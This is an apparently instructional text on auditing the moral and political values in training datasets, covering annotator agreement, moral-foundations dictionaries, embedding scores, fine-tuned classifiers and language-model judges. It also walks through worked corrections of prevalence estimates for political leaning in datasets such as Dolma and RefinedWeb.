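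High agreement between labellers comes partly from discussion. In *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024), three people labelled the values in interview answers and reached a kappa of about 0.53, then talked through their choices and agreed on every one. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) reports kappas above 0.6 for every moral category in Portuguese tweets, but that study also included a round of discussion that raised the scores. In these discussions, people settle on conventions, such as counting a trivia question as wisdom and a request for directions as information seeking. Many of these conventions never reach the codebook, so a newcomer with only the written rules might well label the same questions differently.

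Selecting annotators also raises agreement. Trager and colleagues chose their final five partly for agreeing with others, which removes some of the people who read comments differently. Agreement also depends on the label, since it's easier to tell a request for information from a request for comfort than to decide whether a sarcastic comment appeals to loyalty. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), the kappa between human annotators was 0.90 for care, 0.66 for authority, 0.64 for proportionality, and lower still for equality, loyalty and purity. Agreement can also vary by topic. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a set of Chinese social media posts, reports a kappa of 0.92 for posts about protecting animals and lower figures for topics that are less openly moral.

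An auditor should therefore report agreement for each label, measured on a batch that nobody has discussed. It is also worth giving the codebook to one or two people who did not help write it. If they agree with the team much less than team members agree with each other, the written rules are incomplete, and a language model working from them later will have the same difficulty.

### Annotators' backgrounds

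Annotators can agree on labels because they share a point of view. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) tested how much this affects toxicity ratings, using two online studies with participants of varied backgrounds and politics. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in the African American English dialect as toxic. A dataset's measured toxicity would depend partly on whom the auditor hired to label it, and a filter built on those labels could remove one group's ordinary speech.

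The evidence on moral labels is less direct. *That is Unacceptable* found no significant link between annotators' scores on the moral foundations questionnaire and their gender, age or type of stake in the topic. This result concerns the annotators' own morals rather than their labels, but it suggests that a team balanced by age and gender could still be morally lopsided.

Ren and colleagues looked for personal habits in the labels by training a classifier on the Twitter corpus to predict how each annotator would label a tweet. Without information about who the annotator was, it averaged 62.6 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed labels and false ones. The score rose to 66.8 when the classifier also learned how readily each annotator used each label, which took only 69 extra numbers, and to 72.8 with a fuller model of each annotator. The habits varied by value. Two annotators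 who had seen similar tweets had similar tendencies on care but opposite ones on fairness. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or upbringing, so they couldn't say where the habits came from.

The five main annotators of the Reddit corpus were undergraduates at a private American university, and as a group they leaned liberal and came from wealthier families than average. Trager and colleagues publish these details along with the annotators' own moral questionnaire scores. A team like this might readily notice contempt for the poor in the shelter comment, while a more conservative team might see a plain statement about responsibility. Publishing the details lets a reader judge which way the labels may lean, though it doesn't remove the bias.

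### Disagreement as error or as information

Some disagreement between annotators is a mistake to correct, as when one of them has misread a rule or lost concentration. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the problem is bigger, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so averaging didn't cancel them out. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) finds that interface design can also change the preferences people report.

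The other view is that disagreement is part of what the auditor is trying to measure. Ren and colleagues argue that a single "true" label hides real differences in how people understand moral language, and that a classifier trained on such labels can look more accurate than it is. Trager and colleagues warn that pushing annotators to agree can inflate the measured agreement. They asked their annotators to aim for consistency, but not to ignore their own beliefs to match the others.

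The results from Ren and colleagues count against treating disagreement as random noise, since nobody could predict random noise from an annotator's identity. But they don't show that the differences are moral, because an annotator who misunderstood the definition of purity would be just as predictable as one with unusual views about purity.

An auditor can sometimes find out why annotators disagree by giving them a few of the same documents again some weeks later. If an annotator changes her answer, the first one probably didn't reflect a settled judgment. If two annotators both repeat their answers and still differ, the auditor can ask them why. If the cause is a gap in the codebook, it makes sense to fix the rule and relabel. If they understand the rule the same way but read the text differently, forcing a single answer loses information.

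The rule for combining annotators' labels affects the prevalence that an audit reports. Suppose three annotators read 1,000 comments. All three apply a label to 20 of them, exactly two apply it to another 30, and only one applies it to another 90. By majority vote, the prevalence is 5%. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) counts a moral foundation as present if at least one annotator chose it, and by that rule the prevalence would be 14%. A rule requiring all three would make it 2%. Each figure is correct under its rule, but an auditor who compares two datasets has to use the same rule and the same number of annotators for both, because adding annotators raises the count under the one-vote rule and lowers it under the unanimous one. Keeping every annotator's original labels lets someone else recalculate the result under a different rule.

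## Counting moral words and measuring word embeddings

Annotators can read thousands of documents, but a pretraining dataset may contain billions. The way to scan them all with the least computation is to count the words people tend to use when talking about right and wrong. A related method uses embeddings to measure how close a document's words are in meaning to a few chosen words. Both methods are crude, and an auditor should know how they fail before relying on either.

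### The Moral Foundations Dictionary and its successors

Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt wrote the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) to measure the five original moral foundations in text. It has about 325 entries. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, a comparison of English and Japanese tweets, counts 156 whole words and 168 stems in it. A stem matches every word that begins with it, so "venerat*" matches "venerated" and "veneration". Each foundation has a virtue list, for words about upholding it, and a vice list, for words about violating it. For care, "compassion" is on the virtue list and "kill" is on the vice list. Some words, such as "exploit", which counts towards both care and purity, are on more than one list.

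Jeremy Frimer and colleagues expanded the lists in version 2.0. They began with typical words for each foundation, used an embedding to find others with similar meanings, and decided by hand which to keep. According to Provalis Research's *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*, this raised the average list from about 32 words to about 210. To test the new lists, the team had more than 1,000 people from 58 countries write short essays, each on one of the ten virtues and vices. They compared how frequently each list's words appeared in essays on its subject and in the other essays. The new lists did better on average than the old ones.

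Ordinary readers supplied the judgments for the extended dictionary, or eMFD. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* describes how 854 online annotators highlighted passages in 1,010 news articles, most of them political, with each annotator looking for one assigned foundation. Each of the dictionary's 3,270 words has five weights, one per foundation. A weight is the share of times that annotators looking for that foundation highlighted the word when they saw it. For example, "suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for care because they highlighted it 32% of the time. This method depends less on a few experts' intuitions, but the weights also reflect what was in the news. "Swamp" and "rigged" are among the highest-weighted words for purity, presumably because of American campaign slogans about draining the swamp.

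Other dictionaries include MoralStrength, which scores about 1,000 words for how strongly they relate to each moral foundation, and LibertyMFD, which adds liberty as a foundation (*A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, 2024). In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (2025), Malik, Youk and colleagues built a dictionary on a different theory, that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Their dictionary beat the earlier ones, including the eMFD, in most of ten tests.

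The dictionaries overlap little. The original MFD and MFD 2.0 share 281 words, which is less than half of the original once its stems are written out as words, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither. Two auditors who both report a "moral foundations" score may have counted mostly different words, so an audit should name the dictionary and version.

### Scoring two passages by hand

For the MFD and version 2.0, the usual score for a foundation is

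score = matching words ÷ all words in the document

Dividing word counts by document length is necessary because longer documents contain more words of every kind. In 6,800 Reddit posts about family, the correlation between a post's length and its number of matches was 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD.

Here is an easy case for the MFD:

> It is cruel to leave anyone outside in January. The city should protect people who have nowhere else to go.

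The passage has 20 words. "Cruel" is on the care vice list and "protect" is on the care virtue list, so care scores 2/20, or 10%, and the other foundations score zero, which is a fair summary of the passage. The vice label describes only the word "cruel", since the writer uses both words to defend care. This is one reason many researchers combine the two lists.

The shelter comment, in which a reader praises the council for closing a homeless shelter, has 44 words. "Shelter" is on the care virtue list, and "decent" matches a stem on the purity virtue list. Care and purity score 1/44 each, or 2.3%, and fairness scores zero. The method scores the comment as showing concern for the vulnerable, though the reader celebrates shutting them out, and it misses the argument about who deserves help. The sentence about photographing the queue matches no listed words, so it only adds to the word count.

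The eMFD program instead adds up the weights of the matching words and divides by the number of matches, leaving out all other words. A 500-word recipe whose only match was "suffer" would score 0.32 for care, the same as a passage that used the word in every sentence. An auditor who uses the eMFD should therefore also report how many words matched.

### Comparing a document with seed words

A dictionary gives no credit for a word that isn't on it, however close its meaning. *Dictionaries and distributions* (2018) introduced a method called distributed dictionary representations, which replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning:

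1. Choose a few seed words for the value. For care, they might be "kindness", "compassion", "nurture", "empathy", "suffer", "cruel", "hurt" and "harm".
2. Look up each seed word's embedding and average them to get one vector, f.
3. Average the embeddings of all the words in the document to get another vector, d.
4. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(d, f) = (d · f) / (‖d‖ ‖f‖)

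The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings often have 200 or 300 dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the seed words are "compassion" at (2, 4) and "harm" at (4, 4), so f is (3, 4). The document consists of "nurse" at (3, 5) and "queue" at (5, 1), so d is (4, 3). Both averages have length 5, and the cosine is

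(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

"Nurse" alone would score 0.99 and "queue" alone 0.75. Most words in a document of several hundred are like "queue", so averaging them all can hide the few with moral content.

Kaur and Sasahara (2016), in *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations*, show that word embeddings can detect moral content that word counts miss. They built word vectors from tweets about immorality and compared each tweet with the dictionary's vice words. One tweet, which argued that exposing a government's illegal acts is patriotic, contained no word from the fairness list. It still had a similarity of 0.35 to fairness, because the vectors for words such as "patriotic" and "government" were fairly close to those for the words on the list.

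### Placing a text between two opposites

The seed words for care include both "kindness" and "cruel", so the similarity score can't show which of them a text is closer to. Axis methods are designed to show this. Kwak, An and colleagues (2020), in *FrameAxis*, take a pair of opposites, such as "fair" and "unfair", and subtract one embedding from the other. The result is a direction that runs from the second word to the first. (An auditor can also use the averages of two opposed sets of words.) Each word w in the text then gets a value c, the cosine between its embedding and that direction, and the method calculates two figures:

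bias = Σ n·c / Σ n

intensity = Σ n·(c − B)² / Σ n

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and B is the bias of the whole dataset. Bias shows which pole the text leans towards, and intensity shows how much it uses words near either pole. Suppose B is zero, and half the words in a heated argument about fairness have a value of 0.4 and the other half −0.4. The argument has a bias of zero and an intensity of 0.16. A gardening guide whose words all have values near zero would have a bias and an intensity of about zero, so an auditor who looked only at bias couldn't tell the two texts apart.

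Kwak and colleagues assembled 1,621 pairs of opposite words, enough to explore a dataset without deciding in advance what to look for. To judge whether a result could be due to chance, they drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from the whole dataset and counted how often these gave a result as extreme. They cautioned that the method can't replace close reading.

The choice of embedding also affects the result. In the embedding Kwak and colleagues used, the word "food" has a similarity of 0.43 to "savory" but only 0.16 to "unsavory", so a restaurant review that often mentions food will lean towards "savory" even if the meal was awful. They therefore removed such topic words before scoring.

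### How these methods go wrong

"Closing the shelter was cruel, not necessary" and "Closing the shelter was necessary, not cruel" contain the same seven words. All the methods above ignore word order, so they give both sentences identical scores. The critical reply that quotes "Decent people pay their own way" also gets the same purity match as the original comment.

Words with several senses are another common source of error. "Bully" is in version 2.0, though as an adjective it can mean "excellent". When the MFD's stems are expanded into whole words, its care words include "harmonic", presumably because a stem meant for "harm" and "harmful" also matches it. This error hardly matters in tweets, but pretraining data contain a lot of music theory and mathematics. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that depends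 on context. One tweet praises a governor's honesty and is about authority, while the writer of another looks forward to the next governor because he will bring marriage equality. A program that treats "governor" as a sign of authority will mislabel the second tweet.

Some errors follow stereotypes. Version 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so the Reddit posts about family scored higher on authority when they mentioned a father and higher on care when they mentioned a mother, whatever they said about either parent. A trained classifier showed no such difference. Embeddings also pick up associations from the text they are trained on. When Kaur and Sasahara listed the words closest to each foundation, "homosexual" and "lesbians" appeared under purity, alongside "disgust" and "sinful". "Kashmir" appeared under care, probably because people were tweeting about violence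 there. With those vectors, a neutral article about a lesbian couple's wedding would look like a text about purity. An audit could then mistake prejudices in the tweets for a property of the dataset being audited.

Many moral statements contain no moral words. The sentence about photographs in the shelter comment is one example. Lin and colleagues give another, "we would also like to ban KKK", which makes sense only to someone who knows what the Ku Klux Klan is. Their program looked up the names in each tweet on Wikipedia and added relevant words from the descriptions. With these words and other text features, it did about as well as a single human annotator on tweets about Hurricane Sandy. Looking up names wouldn't help with the sentence about photographs, because it doesn't name anything an encyclopaedia could explain.

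Word lists also go out of date. Version 2.0, which predates Covid, lists "pandemic" under purity. Since 2020 the word has appeared in many pages about school timetables and office rents, so if a newer web crawl scores higher on purity than an older one, this word alone might be the reason. Modern lists can also miss moral language in old books. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* uses version 2.0 as a basis for the modern English moral vocabulary, but a Victorian sermon may well condemn people in words that modern lists leave out.

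For languages other than English, an auditor needs a new dictionary and new checks. The Japanese version described in *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* has 718 terms, more than twice as many as the English original, so raw match rates aren't comparable. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, a study of Japanese Twitter users, warns that differences between the two languages may come from the connotations of particular words rather than culture.

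### How well the scores match human judgments

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* tested these methods on a held-out tenth of about 87,000 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled. It compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a method scores a text with a given foundation higher than a text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Foundation | MFD | Version 2.0 | eMFD | Seed-word similarity |
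|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

These results are poor, and a classifier trained on the same kind of data reached 0.83 to 0.85. The eMFD's scores may also be inflated, because its creators built it from the same news articles that supplied part of the test. The more sophisticated embedding method did worse than counting words on every foundation except fairness and purity, where it beat only the MFD or roughly tied with the newer lists. But the texts averaged just 27 tokens, so there were few words to count. Results also vary with the kind of text. On 115 short descriptions of moral violations, seed-word similarity matched the trained classifier on loyalty, at 0.75.

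Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect what private individuals care about. The Japanese study compared users' own moral concerns with the language of their tweets and concluded that the language reflected differences between individuals. How much users cared about fairness predicted their moral language. Among ordinary American Twitter users, word counts broadly agree with questionnaires. Liberals use more fairness words, and conservatives use more words for loyalty, authority and purity. Politicians don't fit this pattern consistently, perhaps because they choose their words to persuade. Much of a pretraining dataset is also public writing meant to persuade or sell, so the evidence from private individuals may not apply to it.

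Even averages over many documents can change with the method. One study used version 2.0 to label more than 100,000 Reddit discussions in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. It found that every foundation except fairness was prominent in posts about family and marriage. When *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* repeated the analysis with a trained classifier, only loyalty was prominent in those posts. The results also changed for most of the study's 47 topics.

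### What these methods are still good for

The main advantage of counting moral words is that it takes little computation. The GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile* describes running the eMFD over more than 634 million news articles in 65 languages. The program put each article in lower case, removed the punctuation, split it into words and looked them up in the dictionary. An auditor can do the same to every document in a dataset to find sources or periods that look unusual and should be examined more closely.

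Comparisons are more reliable than absolute levels if the method makes similar errors on both sides. The best comparison is between a dataset before and after filtering. If a toxicity filter removes 5% of all documents but 30% of those with several purity words, the auditor has good reason to read what it removed. Comparing a parenting forum with a mathematics site is far less informative, because "mother" and "harmonic" will account for much of any difference in care. To check a difference, the auditor can list the words that contribute most to it and recalculate without the doubtful ones. Kwak and colleagues calculate a word's contribution to the bias by multiplying its value c by its share of the text.

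Word searches can also help find rare documents, much as Trager and colleagues used seed-word similarity to choose comments for their annotators. For a trait found in one document in 10,000, such as advice to humiliate homeless people, a random sample needs about 30,000 documents for a 95% chance of including a case. Suppose a list of words such as "scrounger" and "freeloader" picks out 1% of the dataset and captures half of the cases. Then one in 200 of the selected documents is a case, and a random sample of about 600 of them gives the same chance. The other half of the cases use none of the listed words, so the auditor still needs a random sample of the remaining documents to estimate how many cases the search missed.

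## Labelling at scale with classifiers and language models

Word counts give the same score to "Closing the shelter was cruel, not necessary" and "Closing the shelter was necessary, not cruel." A trained classifier or a prompted language model considers word order and context, so it can often tell the two apart. Both still make mistakes, and even a low error rate produces many wrong labels in a dataset of billions of documents. An auditor needs to know how often a tool errs, in which direction, and on what kind of text.

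### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments approve of shaming poor people. A classifier marks 40 of those 50, and also marks 95 of the other 950 by mistake. Three figures describe its performance:

recall = true cases it marked ÷ all true cases = 40/50 = 80%

false-positive rate = other texts it marked ÷ all other texts = 95/950 = 10%

precision = true cases it marked ÷ everything it marked = 40/135 ≈ 30%

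An auditor who just counted the marks would report a prevalence of 13.5% when the true figure is 5%. The overestimate grows as the value gets rarer, because the 10% false positive rate applies to nearly the whole dataset.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all the labels in a scheme. The classifier above has an F1 of 0.43, but with the same recall and false-positive rate it would score 0.84 on a test set in which half the comments were true cases. Mishra and Morren (2024) found a similar drop in *Eric Fromm at Touché*. They prompted GPT-3.5 to find Schwartz's values in sentences and scored 0.63 on test sets that were roughly half true cases, but 0.23 on the full test set, where most values are rare. They suspected that the different mix of values and words caused the drop.

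F1 can also reward a useless tool. In the GESIS tutorial, a dictionary of value words scores 0.30 on a set of arguments, while a program that assigns every value to every text scores 0.35, even though it would put the prevalence of every value at 100%. For an audit, recall and the false-positive rate are more useful than F1, and the auditor needs them separately for each label.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

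To fine-tune a classifier, researchers take a small language model and train it further on texts that people have labelled. Mformer, the classifier that outperformed the moral dictionaries, consists of five copies of RoBERTa, one for each of the original moral foundations. Its developers trained it on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments from the same collection they drew on to test the dictionaries. Each copy gives a text a score between 0 and 1.

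Mformer's overall AUC is 0.83 to 0.85, but it varies widely between sources. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* reports up to 0.91 on tweets and only 0.71 to 0.75 on news sentences, even though both kinds of text were in the training data. On four external datasets, AUC ranged from 0.95 for authority in short descriptions of wrongdoing to 0.65 in a collection of moral rules of thumb. Labelling errors may explain some of the lower results. For example, Mformer gave the rule "People should temper honesty with compassion, especially when it comes to family" a high score for care, which seems right, but the dataset's annotators hadn't given it that label.

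A good AUC means that a classifier ranks texts well, but estimating prevalence also requires a cut-off. In two case studies, Mformer's developers counted the highest-scoring 20% of texts for each foundation as containing it. This is a sensible way to compare groups of texts, but it fixes every foundation's overall prevalence at 20%, so an auditor can't use it to measure how common a foundation is.

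Most classifiers for Schwartz's values come from a series of competitions called ValueEval. According to *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), the 2023 competition asked entrants to identify the values behind short arguments. The 2024 competition asked them to identify the 19 refined values in sentences from news articles and political manifestos. GESIS offers the winning program as a ready-made tool. It works in nine languages and uses the preceding sentences as context, but it needs a graphics card with 20 GB of memory to run at a reasonable speed.

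Scores on the 2024 task are low. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared many set-ups on the English version, in which about half the sentences express no value. The best classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.31 when given the whole document and some definitions of the values along with the target sentence. For humility, independent thought and not upsetting others, no system reached 0.18. An auditor could use such a classifier to find candidate documents, but its raw counts for those three values would mean very little.

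Both kinds of classifier learned from short texts, while documents in a pretraining dataset can run to thousands of words. GESIS recommends splitting each document into sentences, classifying those, and averaging the results. The rule for combining the results affects how often documents are mislabelled. Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate of 5% per sentence and its errors are independent. If one labelled sentence is enough to count a document, a document of 28 sentences, the average length in the 2024 data, has a 76% chance of being counted wrongly. If at least a tenth of the sentences must be labelled, the chance falls to about 16%.

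### Language models as judges

A language-model judge needs no training examples. The auditor puts the codebook and a document into a prompt and asks for the labels, so changing the value scheme only requires changing the prompt. The wording and layout of the prompt can affect the results a great deal. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini did much better when it labelled all five moral foundations in one answer than when it answered a separate question about each. On Reddit comments, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first didn't help.

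Prompted language models seem to lose less performance than fine-tuned classifiers when the type of text changes. Mformer beat the prompted model on the sources Mformer had trained on, but Chen and colleagues found that the prompted model did better on three of the four outside datasets. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of Mformer's examples, the original model with a good prompt still did better in 12 of 20 comparisons. Yeste and Rosso found the opposite for Schwartz's values, where the best prompted model scored 0.24 and DeBERTa scored 0.31. But DeBERTa had trained on 44,758 sentences from the same collection as the test, and Yeste and Rosso describe their scores for prompted models as a lower bound. An auditor of web text rarely has that many labelled examples from the same source as the text being audited.

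Researchers disagree about whether language-model judges find too much moral content or too little. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompted models missed 58% to 90% of the texts about loyalty and purity. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), Skorski and Landowska tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 texts. The models missed 19.4% of cases on average, compared with 52.7% for human annotators, but their false-positive rate was higher, at 16.1% compared with 10.1%.

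Part of the difference comes from how researchers decide what the right answer is. Skorski and Landowska estimated it statistically, giving more weight to annotators who seemed reliable, and they point out that models look less sensitive when one annotator's vote is enough to make a label count as correct. Their method also has a weakness, because they added each model to the pool as one more annotator, so its labels helped determine the answers they scored it against. The model's labels must have had a large influence on those answers in the news data, which averaged 1.3 human labels per passage.

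They also had an expert review some posts in which the models had found far more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert mostly agreed with the models. In one of these posts, a complaint about an indiscreet therapist, no annotator had marked any moral language. Claude marked all five foundations, and justified purity by saying that the post treats confidentiality as sacred. The annotators clearly missed moral language, since the post calls the therapist's conduct immoral. But by Claude's standard nearly any strong disapproval would count as purity, and an audit would greatly overcount it.

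A false-positive rate of 16.1% is far too high for counting rare values. If 2% of documents appealed to purity and the judge had these average error rates, it would label about 17% of all documents as appealing to purity, and more than nine in ten of those labels would be wrong.

All the models in these comparisons are more than a year old. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but an auditor should test that. Skorski and Landowska also tried GPT-5 mini, a newer but smaller model, on the news passages, and it did worse than the other three on every foundation.

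The main argument for small classifiers is that they need less computation. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two calculations per token for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and training takes about six. Labelling a whole dataset with a 70-billion-parameter judge therefore needs about as much computation as training a 23-billion-parameter model on it. The version of DeBERTa that did best for Yeste and Rosso has 184 million parameters and would need less than 1/300 as much computation as the judge. Asking a judge about each value separately adds to the time. Mishra and Morren needed three to four hours per value with GPT-3.5, or two to three days for all 19, to label one test set of sentences. A judge is therefore best suited to labelling a sample. An auditor who needs a label on every document can train a small classifier on the judge's labels, but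 the classifier will also learn the judge's mistakes.

### Political leaning in six datasets

Ceron and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as a judge to measure political leaning in the training data of three open model families. The model labelled roughly 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each of six datasets as left, neutral or right. They prompted it to consider partisan language, agreement with progressive or conservative policies, and one-sidedness.

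| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pretraining, OLMo 2 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Midtraining, OLMo 2 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | Fine-tuning, OLMo 2 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 12 |
| DPO mix | Preference training, OLMo 2 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6 |

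The judge found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. The two groups also came from different kinds of sources, which a single percentage for each doesn't show. Blogs were the largest source of political text overall, but among the 25 most common websites in Dolmino, they supplied 21% of the right-leaning documents and 7% of the left-leaning ones. Well-known news outlets supplied 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones. The main left-leaning sources were *The Guardian* and *HuffPost*. The main right-leaning sources were blogs and sites such as Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, so a model trained on Dolmino would be exposed to conservative views mostly through amateur or fundamentalist writing.

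Left- and right-leaning documents also often discussed the same topics in different terms. On climate, right-leaning documents stressed economic stability and national sovereignty, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority.

### Correcting the prevalence for the judge's errors

If an auditor knows a judge's recall and false-positive rate, it's possible to work back from the share of documents it marked to the true share. The marked documents consist of true cases that the judge caught and other documents that it marked by mistake:

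observed = true × recall + (1 − true) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true prevalence gives

true = (observed − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the 1,000 comments, this is (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), which gives the correct 5%.

Ceron and colleagues publish the figures needed for this correction but don't make it. They tested the judge on 4,434 articles from popular American news sites, which two experts had rated for political leaning, with a third annotator settling disagreements. Recall was 66% for both left and right. The judge called 14.1% of the neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning. Together with the number of articles in each class, these rates reproduce the paper's published precision of 65% for left and 72% for right.

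For left-leaning documents in Dolma, the correction gives

(4.2 − 14.1)/(66 − 14.1) ≈ −19%

and for right-leaning ones about −7%. A negative prevalence is impossible, so the error rates from news can't hold for web text. If they did, the judge would have marked about 14% of Dolma as left-leaning even if it contained no politics at all.

This isn't surprising, because neutral news articles are often about politics and easy to misread, while most neutral web pages are not. Ceron and colleagues found that the documents the judge had labelled neutral were largely non-political. The false-positive rates on web text must therefore be much lower, but nobody knows how much lower, and the answer matters a great deal. The table below shows the corrected figures if both rates fell by the same factor and recall stayed at 66%.

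| False-positive rates compared with news | Dolma, left | Dolma, right | RefinedWeb, left | RefinedWeb, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| One fifth | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One quarter | 1.1% | 0.2% | Below zero | Below zero |

At a tenth of the news rates, the published figures are about right. At a fifth, Dolma still leans left but RefinedWeb is balanced.

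RefinedWeb's lean can vanish in this way because the judge's errors skew left. The judge mislabelled neutral news as left-leaning 2.6 times as often as right-leaning (14.1 ÷ 5.5), and the ratios of left to right labels in the four pretraining and midtraining datasets range from 2.3 to 3.1. A dataset with no political lean could therefore produce a similar ratio through labelling errors alone. The similarity doesn't prove that this happened, since a real imbalance could be the same size by coincidence.

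The imbalance in the fine-tuning data, however, is probably real, unless chatbot answers cause kinds of mistakes that news articles don't. The judge marked only 0.12% of these data as right-leaning, so its false-positive rate for that label can't have been higher than 0.12%. If mistaken left-leaning labels were 2.6 times as common, they would explain about 0.3 of the 1.5 percentage points.

Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the judge. They counted documents from news outlets whose leaning experts had rated, giving extra weight to right-leaning outlets because the list contained fewer of them. By this measure, left-leaning outlets supplied 59% of such documents in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Dolmino. This is good evidence that the news in these datasets leans left, though by less than two to one. However, the check covers only about 1% of the sampled documents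 in Dolma and leaves out the blogs that supply much of the right-leaning text.

### The correlation with the models' stances

Ceron and colleagues had the judge decide whether each document it had marked as left or right supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. They defined a dataset's stance on a policy as the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. They then correlated these stances with the answers of the models trained on the data.

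The average correlation over seven pairs of model and dataset was 0.87. It ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 for the OLMo 2 models and was 0.82 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.63, which was not statistically significant. Each correlation was calculated from only eight points, one per policy. With eight independent policies, a correlation of 0.87 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.43 to 0.98, but these policies aren't independent, since people who favour more welfare spending also tend to favour environmental protection.

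The seven pairs also add less evidence than they seem to, because the pretraining datasets are so alike. The stances in The Pile, Pythia's pretraining dataset, correlate at 0.99 with those in Dolma, so comparing Pythia with Dolma instead of The Pile would give much the same result.

The judge, Llama, could also have inflated the correlation, because it learned from web text much like the text it was labelling. If it tends to label ambiguous documents as favouring welfare, and the tested models tend to favour welfare too, the data and the models will look more alike than they are.

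An open foreign policy was the one policy that went against the pattern. The base models supported it, while the pretraining data leaned slightly against it. Ceron and colleagues found that the questions put to the models were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about subjects such as Guantánamo and the war in Ukraine. The same policy label can therefore measure different things in a model and in its training data.

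Ceron and colleagues say themselves that the correlation doesn't establish cause. That would take controlled experiments.

### The judge's own leanings

Language models have moral and political leanings, which may affect how they label other people's writing. Chen and colleagues warn that a model's biases could surface in its labels. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave moral foundations questions to models from most of the major developers. The models' answers differed from each other and from those of a representative sample of people, and the differences were larger for more capable models. A more capable model may therefore follow a codebook more accurately without being any closer to ordinary opinion.

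It's hard to predict how a judge model's political leaning will skew its labels. A left-leaning judge might label left-wing views as neutral common sense, which would make a dataset look more conservative than it is. It might also detect left-wing ideas too readily, even in text where they're barely present. In the news test, Llama labelled 5.6% of right-leaning articles as left-leaning, but only 1.4% of left-leaning articles as right-leaning. Together with its mistakes on neutral articles, this suggests that it overcounts the left. However, it also labelled a slightly larger share of left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones as neutral (32% against 28%). The experts who rated the articles may have had leanings too, and the comparison can't separate theirs from the model's.

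Changing the model that labels the texts can affect the results as much as changing the dataset. When Skorski and Landowska gave two models the same tweets and prompt, the false-positive rate for fairness was 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.7% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude also missed fewer real cases. In a dataset where 10% of the texts appealed to fairness, Claude would label about 32% of the texts as doing so, and DeepSeek about 15%.

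An auditor can test a judge for political bias by writing matched pairs of comments. One might praise the council for closing the Mill Street shelter and call its users spongers, while the other praises the council for keeping it open and calls its opponents heartless. If the judge marks the first kind as right-leaning much more often than the second as left-leaning, its counts for the two sides aren't comparable. It also helps to run a second judge from another developer. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models trained on similar text can share a bias.

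### Checking the judge on the dataset itself

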